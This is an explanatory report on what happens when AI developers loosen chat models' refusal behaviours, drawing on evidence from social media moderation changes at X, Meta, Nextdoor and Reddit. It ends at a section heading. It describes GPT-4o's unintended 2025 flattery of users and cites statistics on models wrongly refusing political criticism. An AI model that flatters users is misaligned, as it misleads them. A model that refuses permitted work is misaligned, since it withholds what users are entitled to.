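# What happens when developers deliberately loosen an AI model's safety behaviors

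## What developers change when they loosen a chat model

A chat model is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama or xAI's Grok. All of them decline some requests, which is called refusal, and developers decide roughly which requests their models refuse. They revise that decision often. Developers loosen a model when they deliberately permit something it used to refuse or restrict. Loosening also describes a social media platform's decision to stop removing or limiting some kind of post. Restoring the restriction is called a reversal.

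Wherever a developer draws the line, the model makes two kinds of error. It refuses some harmless requests (mistaken refusal, which researchers call over-refusal), and it carries out some requests that are harmful under the developer's rules or a test's rules (harmful compliance). Loosening a model should reduce mistaken refusals and may increase harmful compliance, but the size of one effect relative to the other varies a great deal from one change to the next. A forecast therefore needs to start from reference cases, which are past events with measured outcomes.

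### Five parts that produce a refusal

Developers shape a chat model's refusals through a written specification, training, a system prompt, separate filters, and limits on who gets access. These take effect at different speeds, and outsiders can observe some of them much more easily than others.

A behavior specification is a developer's written account of how its model should act. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since May 2024. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 27, 2025, assigns every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, such as the ban on helping with illicit behavior. Only OpenAI can vary a system rule, for instance by product or by the user's age. The next two levels are defaults that outside companies building on the model can change, followed by defaults that users can change. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which even a hint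 can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate switches off the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI can therefore loosen the Model Spec by rewriting a rule, or by keeping the wording and moving the rule down a level so that more people can switch it off. Anyone can compare the dated versions, which makes this the most visible of the five parts, but it is also the furthest from what users experience. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the text is around zero to three months ahead of its models and that training may lag behind it. In the company's own tests, GPT-4o followed the Spec 72% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, so predictions about a model based on the document alone will be wrong fairly often.

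Training turns the text into behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers take a base model already trained on a large body of text and train it on ideal responses written by people or other models. The model then answers many prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. To loosen a model during this process, a developer replaces examples of declining with examples of answering, or changes the ratings so that declining scores lower. The model then also responds differently to similar requests, sometimes across a wider range than anyone intended.

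Retraining takes weeks or months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, although the April 2025 update took only two days to reach all users once it was ready. Outsiders see little of this process; for example, OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

Outsiders can track changes in a model by asking it the same questions repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and counts the refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems they tested. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. They also found changes that nobody had announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more Israel-related text in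 August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text on medication abortion in early September. Both changes made the models stricter, but the method would detect an unannounced loosening just as well, provided that the topic was on the list.

The quickest part to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A developer can edit it without retraining the model. When the April 2025 update turned out to flatter users, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the problem. Restoring the older model, which began on Monday, took about 24 hours. Developers can also loosen a model this way, by deleting a caution or adding a permission. xAI's trouble with Grok in July 2025 followed a change to its standing instructions. Such edits are hard to see. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that companies building on its models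 may not know that its system messages exist or what they contain.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes how a less capable model answers instead of Fable 5 when a question touches certain topics, such as some in cybersecurity. Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively and said they sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. A developer loosens a filter by raising the threshold at which it acts or by removing a topic from those it covers.

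Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, and had a new filter by July 1, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). That change tightened the safeguards and took about three weeks at most. Adjusting the threshold of an existing filter should be much faster. Outsiders cannot see the threshold, so they have to infer it from what gets through.

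Lastly, a developer can loosen limits on access without changing the model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. In June 2026, Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for its successor through recently expanded verification programs. How quickly access widens depends on how long vetting takes. The public can see that a program exists, but not what the admitted organizations ask the model or how it answers.

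### When the weights are open

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. When a model has open weights, as Meta's Llama 4 does, anyone can download, copy and alter its parameters. Whoever runs a copy writes the system prompt, chooses whether to have filters, decides who can use it, and can ignore the developer's specification. Only the training is built into the downloaded model, and someone with enough skill and computing power can redo that too.

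Unlike with a hosted model, a developer who loosens an open model cannot fully reverse the decision. The developer can publish a stricter successor but cannot recall the copies people already have. The public can see the release, but mostly cannot see how people later modify their copies.

### The Model Spec as a public record

OpenAI has openly announced one loosening of its Model Spec, in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company embraced "intellectual freedom" and wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", so long as the model is not causing significant harm. The model still could not give bomb-making instructions, but it was supposed to answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully.

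Records of a loosening can be wrong even when the developer announced it publicly. In its October 2025 Spec, OpenAI still barred erotica outside contexts such as art or science, and described a "grown-up mode" as something it was exploring. But the OECD's *OpenAI loosens ChatGPT content rules with adult mode, reduces censorship*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that OpenAI had introduced an "adult mode". The entry lists the change as a hazard with no reported harm.

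On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the whole Model Spec. It argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now has five headings. The first and most basic is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose and act for themselves, and taking care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, added a section on using context such as past conversations, and added defaults on supporting people's own choices and following social norms. Constantin noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most rules remain defaults that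 users and developers can change. OpenAI again conceded that its models do not yet fully reflect the text.

OpenAI's 2026 revision of its Model Spec dropped rules but did little to loosen refusals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found no change to the red lines, OpenAI's commitments that nobody should use its models for such things as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or child abuse. The order of authority also stayed essentially the same. One rule, the duty to control and communicate side effects, moved down from root level, which nobody can override, to user level. However, a new root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz judged the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

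### Why developers loosen

Developers know that many refusals are mistakes. OpenAI's Model Spec lists errors such as refusing to give out the phone number of a mayor's office and refusing to roast a balding professor who asked for it.

Models also mistakenly refuse to write political criticism, which has more serious consequences. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such speech and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, although the testers were in Australia, where no such restriction applied. Some models cited a policy against criticizing named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board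 could not establish the cause, but a developer who loosened a model to allow this kind of criticism would be correcting a fault.

Users also complain, and OpenAI attributes its interest in a grown-up mode to the many users and developers who supported the idea after the first Model Spec came out.

Competition adds to the pressure to loosen models, and it is hard to separate from charges of political bias because the same companies raise both. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports that Meta and xAI presented their models as willing to answer what others refuse. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused under 2% of debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Its stated reason was that leading models "historically have leaned left", as quoted in 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen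 Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals are part of what makes a model usable by many people, and wondered why a company would advertise having fewer. Meta's figures don't settle that disagreement because they don't show how many of the lost refusals were mistaken.

The charge of bias has some support. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024), Ruth Appel cites several studies that found a left-leaning tilt in models such as ChatGPT, but warns that such measurements can change with the wording of the question. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI made its February 2025 change shortly after a new US administration took office. They add that in July 2025 the administration announced it would contract only for models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The timing of OpenAI's change is suggestive, but it does not establish why the company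 acted.

Engagement, meaning how much and how long people use a product, is the reason with the least public evidence, partly because no developer would want to give it. OpenAI has pledged in the Model Spec to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on site. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide allege that the company relaxed its self-harm guidance to keep people talking. The flattering update of April 2025 is better documented. OpenAI had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the people who tried the new version liked it, and the company launched it although some expert testers felt that something was off. Relying on users' approval could make the model more flattering even if nobody at OpenAI intended that.

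### Accidents and jailbreaks

GPT-4o began flattering users after an April 2025 update, but OpenAI did not intend this, so the update was not a deliberate loosening. It is good evidence of how fast a developer can change a model and reverse the change, but weaker evidence of what happens when a developer permits something on purpose. Jailbreaking is also different, because the developer keeps the rule and a user finds wording that gets around it.

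Deliberate and accidental loosening can be hard to tell apart from outside the company. Repeated testing can show that a model began answering a question in a given month, but not whether anyone decided that it should. The known cases of deliberate loosening come largely from announcements, scandals and lawsuits, so they overrepresent changes that a company was proud of and changes that ended badly, and leave out routine ones.

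### Why the evidence comes from platforms

Social media platforms fill part of that gap. Platform moderation means deciding which posts and accounts to remove, limit or label, and carrying out those decisions. Companies such as Meta and X (formerly Twitter) have tightened and relaxed their rules many times, often with a dated public announcement. Much of the result is public, so outsiders can compare counts from before and after a change.

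Three terms recur in that work. Prevalence is the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content. If five out of 10,000 views are of posts that break the rules, prevalence is 0.05%. Deplatforming is banning a person or community from a platform. Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to another service when one service restricts it, or back when that service relaxes its restrictions.

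The Oversight Board urges AI companies to learn from two decades of experience at social media and search companies. Appel argues that, for regulation, AI differs from those earlier technologies mostly in degree. AI companies and the older platforms must all moderate content, do so through systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and have faced accusations of political bias.

But her comparison also shows differences that matter for a forecast. A platform connects people to each other and can serve endless posts, while a chat model usually answers one person at a time and stops. Platforms mostly act after a post has appeared, and users can often see that it was removed, but a model's developer acts before the user sees anything, and the user may never know.

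Loosening a model changes what material gets made, unlike relaxing a platform's rules, which changes how far existing material spreads. The results are also harder to measure, because conversations with a model are private and only the developer holds the logs. Outside researchers therefore cannot estimate how common a given kind of material is, as they can for public posts.

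## What was measured when X and Meta relaxed their rules

Elon Musk bought X, then called Twitter, in October 2022. Meta loosened moderation on Facebook and Instagram in January 2025. Both events are natural experiments, meaning changes that researchers did not arrange but can study by comparing the periods before and after. The results are hard to interpret because each company changed several things at once, close to a US election, and nobody had an unchanged copy of the platform for comparison.

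### X after October 2022

Musk had promised fewer restrictions on what people could post. After he bought the company, most of its workers were laid off or resigned, including many who worked on moderation. The company dissolved its outside safety advisory council and reinstated several influential accounts it had suspended for promoting hate. Its new slogan was "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning that hateful posts might stay up but fewer people would see them. In April 2023, X deleted the protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy.

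Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, measured hate speech from January 2022 to June 9, 2023, which includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. They collected English-language posts that contained a word from a list of slurs, sampling five random five-minute windows each day. Because many posts containing slurs are not hateful, they scored the posts with Perspective, a Google tool that rates text for toxicity. They kept posts that scored at least 0.7, excluding any that appeared sexually explicit.

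They then checked the filter by hand. In random samples of 100 posts, 44 were clearly harmful before filtering and 91 were after. The remaining errors were mostly posts objecting to a slur, posts by people using a slur about their own group, and pornography. For comparison, the team collected ordinary posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell".

The estimated number of hate posts per week averaged 2,179 before the purchase and 3,246 after it, a rise of about 50%. Ordinary posts rose by 8%, so hate posts grew by nearly 40% relative to them. The weekly totals are scaled up from short windows, and the sample itself contains roughly 40 hate posts a week before the purchase and under 60 after. That is enough to establish a rise over many months, but the figure for any single week is unreliable. The biggest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of a beer brand that had featured a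 transgender woman in an advertisement. Without the peak week, the rise is 44%.

Posts with transphobic slurs increased most, from about 115 a week to 418. Racist posts rose by 42% and homophobic ones by about a third. The transphobia figure is uncertain because 115 a week corresponds to about two posts in the sample. An earlier study of the weeks right after the purchase found that hate posts had doubled. Hickey and colleagues think their figure is lower partly because they dropped one insult about intellectual disability from their list of slurs.

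The paper's figures for likes are less consistent. Weekly likes on hate posts rose 70%, from 4,158 to 7,066, but the abstract describes this as a doubling. Likes on ordinary posts rose 4% according to the introduction and 24% according to the results section, where the printed averages (64.0 million and 84.6 million) imply 32%. Likes on hate posts grew faster by any of these figures, but comparing 70% with 4% probably overstates the difference.

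Likes stand in for views here because X did not publish view counts before Musk bought it, and posts with more likes also tended to have more views in the 2023 data. The rise in likes counts against Musk's claim that views of hate speech were falling, but most of the extra likes came from an increase in the number of hate posts. The average hate post got 2.7 likes, up from 2.4, and the change in reposts was not statistically significant. So there is little sign that X was showing each hateful post to many more people.

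The cause of the rise is less clear, because it began just before Musk took over. Hickey and colleagues do not attribute it to any policy. They suggest that users may have expected looser rules and acted early, which would mean that a company's announcement can change what people post before moderation changes. They also note that the US midterm elections fell shortly after the purchase.

Another reason to doubt that weaker enforcement explains all of it is that Twitter had already been removing little hate speech. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets drawn from all public tweets posted on September 21, 2022, about five weeks before the purchase. Of these, 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets disappeared only slightly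 more often than harmless ones, while scams and adult content disappeared far more often.

Musk ran the company for most of those five months, so the 80% figure covers his management as well as the previous one. But the researchers also cite a 2020 estimate that only 3.6% of hateful English tweets were gone after a month.

If a platform that removes 20% of hateful posts stops removing any, the number left up rises by a quarter. For the number to rise by 50%, people also have to post more. This is only a rough plausibility check, because the slurs that Hickey and colleagues counted are a narrower category, which Twitter may have removed more reliably. Still, it suggests that a forecast should account for how well a company enforced a rule before dropping it. Dropping a rarely enforced rule should change little, apart from the announcement's effect on people's behavior.

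Musk had promised to tighten one area, spam bots. Hickey and colleagues found no reduction there, and possibly an increase.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta's loosening is easier to date because chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced it on January 7, 2025. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) describes the changes.

Meta's revised rules on hateful conduct allowed users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill, say that gay people don't belong in the military, or blame Chinese people for COVID-19. The company also removed a sentence saying that hateful speech can promote violence offline.

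Meta also changed its automated detection. Its filters had scanned for every kind of violation, but from then on they would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as those involving drugs or terrorism. For anything milder, the company would wait for a user to report it. Platformer thought this might be the most important change. For a chat model, the equivalent would be roughly to raise a filter's threshold while leaving most of the written specification alone. For example, a threat to kill a politician still broke Meta's rules.

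Meta stopped paying outside organizations to check facts in the United States and replaced them with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to each other's posts. It also started showing people more political content, which it had been limiting. This change got less attention, but it makes the later evidence much harder to interpret.

Ten current and former Meta employees told Platformer that harmful speech was likely to increase substantially. Zuckerberg argued that the old systems made too many mistakes. Platformer fiercely criticized the decision but agreed with him about the mistakes. For example, Meta had accidentally blocked teenagers from searching for LGBTQ content for months.

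### Meta's own numbers

Meta judges its moderation mainly by prevalence, an estimate of how much violating content people actually saw. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) explains why. Of the hate speech Meta removed, its software found over 97% before any user complained, but that figure leaves out everything the company missed.

Meta first reported results after the change in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Someone who viewed 10,000 posts would have seen about one more bullying post and two or three more violent ones. The loosening applied less to teenagers, because Meta's automated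 systems still hid bullying and similar content from them.

The benefit was fewer mistaken removals, the platform counterpart of a model's mistaken refusals. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of the millions of items it removed each day in December 2024 were mistakes. The company switched off the automated systems that made the most errors, required more confidence before removing anything, and sometimes added extra layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By the next quarter, they were down by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

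Those are counts of mistakes, though, and a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if it is no more careful. Meta was removing a lot less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, and that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the drop in mistakes.

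Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave for the first time the percentage of the company's removals worldwide that were correct, which was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, the averages were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The December 2024 estimate implies that 80–90% of removals had been correct, so accuracy seems to have improved, but not by enough to explain a three-quarters fall in mistakes. If the US followed the same pattern as the world, much of that fall came from removing less, though people whose legitimate posts stayed up still benefited.

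Violent and graphic content is the category in which Meta's own data moved most.

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
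| Fourth quarter 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured prevalence of violent content tripled in a year and a half, but the increase can't all be attributed to the looser rules, because a change in how reviewers label samples can also raise the figure without anyone seeing more violence. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta added that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which makes the newest figures even harder to compare with the old ones.

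But Meta did accept part of the blame in its report on the second quarter of 2025, where it wrote that violent content had increased because of the changes it made to reduce mistakes, and that it had since taken steps to bring the figure down. This is the clearest statement of cause in either natural experiment, and Meta had the most reason to avoid making it. The increase also shows the expected trade-off, because more violent posts got through when Meta required more certainty before removing a post.

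Another weakness of prevalence as a measure of loosening is that it counts only views of content that breaks the current rules. When Meta decided that users could call gay people mentally ill, views of posts that did so no longer counted. Prevalence of hateful conduct could therefore stay flat or fall while users saw more of what the old rules prohibited.

### Counts and rates on politicians' pages

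The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published the best-known outside study of Meta's change, *Safety Off*, in June 2026. CCDH had predicted that abuse would surge after the change. The study covered nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party, from the six months before the change and the six months after. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to identify abusive comments.

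Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600. The total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million before Meta relaxed its rules to 5.6 million after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Dividing the counts by these totals gives approximate rates.

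| Type of comment | Count before | Count after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 | up 28% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 | up about two thirds |
| Hate | 6,900 | just over 30,000 | 31 | 54 | up about 70% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 | none |

As a share of all comments, the increases were smaller than in the raw counts and varied by category. Bullying grew at exactly the same rate as total comments, while threats and hate grew much faster. If threats had grown at the same rate as total comments, there would have been about 4,600 after the change. There were 7,600, so the growth in comments does not account for about 3,000 of them. Comments threatening Donald Trump rose from 800 to 1,900, but if those came from the same collection, their share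 of all comments did not rise.

Members of Congress received an average of 76 threats in six months, up from 18, which leaves them worse off whatever other commenters are doing. But the rate of threats is a better measure than the count of what weaker moderation did, because the total probably grew for other reasons. Meta had started recommending political content again, and a new administration had just taken office.

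Ynetnews reports that a manual check found the AI labeling to be about 79% accurate. This probably means that the checkers agreed with about four in five of the flags, since a 21% error rate across all the comments would be over 1.6 million errors, and the models flagged only about 102,000 comments as abusive. If so, the true counts are lower than the published ones. The comparison between the two periods still holds if the models made errors at the same rate in both.

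When Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on a representative sample of tweets, it caught most of the hateful ones only by wrongly flagging many others. The other classifiers they tested often mistook crude or aggressive language for hate. If Facebook's political arguments became angrier in 2025 without becoming abusive, CCDH's method could have counted some of that anger as abuse.

Data from Meta's transparency reports support the idea that enforcement weakened. According to Ynetnews, the company automatically removed 35 million harmful items in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after. User reports, which Meta had said it would rely on instead, rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report had led to a removal, this would have offset less than 3% of the drop.

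Fewer mistakes cannot account for the whole drop either. If two in ten of the original 35 million removals were errors, the top of Meta's estimate, eliminating all of them would reduce removals by only 7 million, and they fell by 17.8 million. Some of the rest must be speech the new rules allow. The remainder is probably content that still breaks the rules but that Meta no longer finds, unless users started posting less of it.

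Meta disputed the report. According to an AFP story in The Star's *Watchdog*, a spokesman said that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025" and that the company could not address the claims because it had not seen the report in advance. Ynetnews cites the magazine *WIRED* as reporting that Meta had received examples of the comments beforehand, and adds that many of them reportedly disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, they presumably broke rules still in force and had been missed because detection was weaker.

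The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that fights antisemitism, had tried something similar a year earlier, and its results are an even clearer example of how a count can mislead. ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) collected 337,763 comments from the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between January 1 and April 7, 2025. It found an average of 6.5 antisemitic comments a day until February 4 and almost 30 a day afterwards.

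But the total number of comments rose eightfold on the same date. From the ADL's figures, the pages must have received roughly 630 comments a day before February 4 and 5,000 a day after it. The antisemitic share therefore fell from about 1.0% to about 0.6%. JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy* reports that a Meta spokesman replied by quoting the ADL's document as noting a "decrease in the rate of antisemitic comments". The company also said that all but one of the examples in the ADL's report would have been acceptable under the old rules.

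By contrast, a JNS opinion article, *The data makes it undeniable*, cites the ADL as finding that toxic comments in general rose 13-fold, which would mean that their share went up by about 60%. The ADL's press release describes the proportions of both toxic and antisemitic comments as relatively consistent, but neither figure fits that description well.

The ADL took the surge in comments as a sign that Meta was turning down all of its moderation. This doesn't seem plausible, because Meta would have to have been deleting seven out of every eight comments in January for moderation alone to explain an eightfold rise. It is far more likely that Facebook started showing these pages to more people, or that political events drew more people to them. The data also begin six days before Zuckerberg's announcement, and the jump came four weeks after it, so the "before" period mostly falls after the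 loosening. The ADL's count is therefore weak evidence about Meta's rules, although the politicians did receive more antisemitic abuse.

A more recent ADL test covers only the period after Meta's 2025 rollback. Jewish Insider (2026) reports that Instagram left up 93% of the extremist and hateful content that the ADL reported, and links this to the rollback. But according to the ADL's September 2024 scorecard, cited in its press release on Congress, Facebook and Instagram had acted on none of the antisemitic content that the ADL reported as an ordinary user. The two tests may have used different material, but together they give no reason to think that Meta's handling of reports got worse.

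### How a flat average and a steep rise can both be true

Meta's claim that prevalence held steady and CCDH's claim that threats quadrupled can both be correct. If a million views on Facebook included 700 views of bullying, prevalence would be 0.07%. If one of those 700 views was of abuse aimed at a member of Congress, and abuse of that kind quadrupled, the total would rise to 703 and prevalence to 0.0703%. Meta publishes its estimates as ranges a hundredth of a percentage point wide, so the increase would not show up.

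CCDH found about 54,000 additional abusive comments in six months. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, so an increase of that size is too small to show up in any platform-wide average.

Meta's way of measuring bullying widens the gap. According to the bullying section of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the prevalence figure covers only cases that a reviewer can recognize without context, and the rules allow harsher criticism of public figures than of private individuals. Some of what CCDH classed as bullying of politicians probably didn't qualify for Meta's count.

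When a company relaxes its rules on hateful conduct, posts it now permits no longer count as violations, which also makes violation counts from before and after the change harder to compare. Judging both periods by the same standard avoids this problem. Hickey and colleagues used the same slur list and filter throughout, and CCDH applied its own categories to both halves of its sample. Meta could have reviewers grade recent posts under its December 2024 rules, but none of its reports contain such a figure. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* records that three campaign groups, which had surveyed 7,000 of Meta's users, asked the company to hire an outsider to assess the change.

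A developer that loosens a chat model could run into all of these problems. If the model has far more users than it did a year ago, harmful answers can multiply while their share of all answers stays flat. If the developer has rewritten the model's specification, some of those answers will no longer count as harmful. And if the harm falls on a small group, such as teenagers in crisis, an average over all conversations will barely change. To avoid these problems, the developer could keep judging answers by the old rules and publish the number and share that are harmful, both overall and for the groups most at risk.

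## What bans and removals show about the opposite change

Researchers have studied new restrictions much more often than loosened ones, and usually with better designs. Some have run randomized trials, and others have compared restricted users with similar people whom the restriction didn't affect, a comparison that was missing when X and Meta relaxed their rules. But these studies help predict what loosening will do only if lifting a restriction reverses the effects of imposing it, which is more plausible for some effects than for others.

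### Hiding posts and deleting them

The strongest evidence comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, who join with their real names and home addresses. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized controlled trials of filters for offensive content. Each trial compared 50,000 members who had a filter with 50,000 who did not.

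The 2022 filter hid a comment only after a member reported it and Nextdoor's software predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had already seen the comment by then, so the filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. From November 2023, Nextdoor tested a filter that didn't wait for reports. Perspective, the Google tool that Hickey and colleagues used on X, scored each post and comment almost as soon as someone wrote it, and the filter hid anything that scored at least 0.7. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and of offensive comments by about 70%.

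Neither filter measurably changed how often members visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts they wrote. Of the 24 outcomes the trials tracked besides views of offensive content, only the average toxicity of the comments members saw changed, falling by 4.8% with the 2023 filter and 2.6% without it.

So switching off a silent filter should change what people see much more than what they do. But the trials can't rule out every change in behavior. Before the 2023 trial, offensive posts made up only about 0.06% of the posts that members viewed, so removing nearly all of them barely altered a typical feed. Members also wrote only about two offensive comments per 1,000 people in two months, so the trial could reliably detect only a rise or fall of roughly half. Because the filter worked on readers' screens, authors in both groups lost the same share of their audience. If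 losing readers discourages people from writing offensive posts, these trials would not have detected that effect.

Deletion seems to work differently. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scores comments for how likely they are to break the rules, then hides or deletes those that score above a cutoff. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares comments just above and just below a cutoff. These comments are nearly alike, so a difference in what happens next probably comes from the intervention. In threads of 20 or fewer comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people in the thread. Its effect on the commenter's own rule-breaking also outlasted its effect on how much they commented, which suggests that people kept commenting but were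 more careful. Hiding a comment had small effects that were not statistically significant.

Grüning and Katsaros think the difference is that Facebook notifies commenters when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one. That is plausible, but deletion and hiding differ in other ways, and neither study varied notification alone. A trial that hid comments and notified only half of the commenters would test this explanation.

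A chat model's refusal is more like deletion with notice than deletion without it, because the person who asked can see it. If refusals have taught some people not to ask, loosening the model would bring back some of those requests as well as answering the ones people already make. But deletion also affects other people in the thread, and a private conversation has no equivalent of that effect.

### Reddit's bans

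In 2015, under a new anti-harassment policy, Reddit banned five of its forums, called subreddits, including a racist one and one that mocked fat people. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) summarizes research on the effects. The research found that members of the banned forums interacted less with the site, that those who stayed used far less hate speech, and that their attempts to set up replacement forums failed.

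In June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 more subreddits. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) tracked what 16,540 regular users of the 15 most popular ones posted elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban. They compared these users with about 17,000 users of three large subreddits that Reddit had not banned. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group, which removes trends common to both groups.

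Of the affected users, 15.6% stopped posting on Reddit altogether, compared with about 2% of the others. Those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, whose toxicity fell by 4.1%. Affected users posted 32% fewer comments after the ban, but users in the comparison group also posted 28% fewer, so the raw drop overstates the ban's effect. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis without a comparison group, reported a 6.6% fall in toxicity, though it also averaged the scores differently.

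A fall of 4.1% is small, but it leaves out the ban's most direct effect, which was to close forums where the same users had posted 2.2 million comments in the months before. However, about 5% of the users who stayed became more toxic, by over 70% of the group's earlier average. Cima and colleagues call these users resentful, but found that most of them did not become more active or attract more engagement.

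Reddit also has a milder measure, the quarantine, which keeps a subreddit out of search results and puts a warning in front of it. Cima and colleagues review studies with conflicting findings on whether a quarantine changed behavior on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. One study found less activity and toxicity but more polarization, while two others found little change.

Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022) found worse effects from Reddit's bans in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*. They studied three banned communities whose members had set up new sites, and compared people who posted on both Reddit and the new site with similar people who posted only on Reddit. Toxicity on Reddit rose by 20% to 41% more among those who used both. It also rose among those who stayed only on Reddit, whereas Cima and colleagues had found a small fall.

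Differences between the two samples explain at least part of this conflict. Half of the people in the spillover study's sample had joined the new sites, and the other half were chosen to resemble them, but only about a tenth of the users whom the researchers could track had joined. The smaller, negative figure is therefore a better guide to the average member of a banned community, while the spillover study better describes the most committed members.

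### Twitter after January 6, 2021

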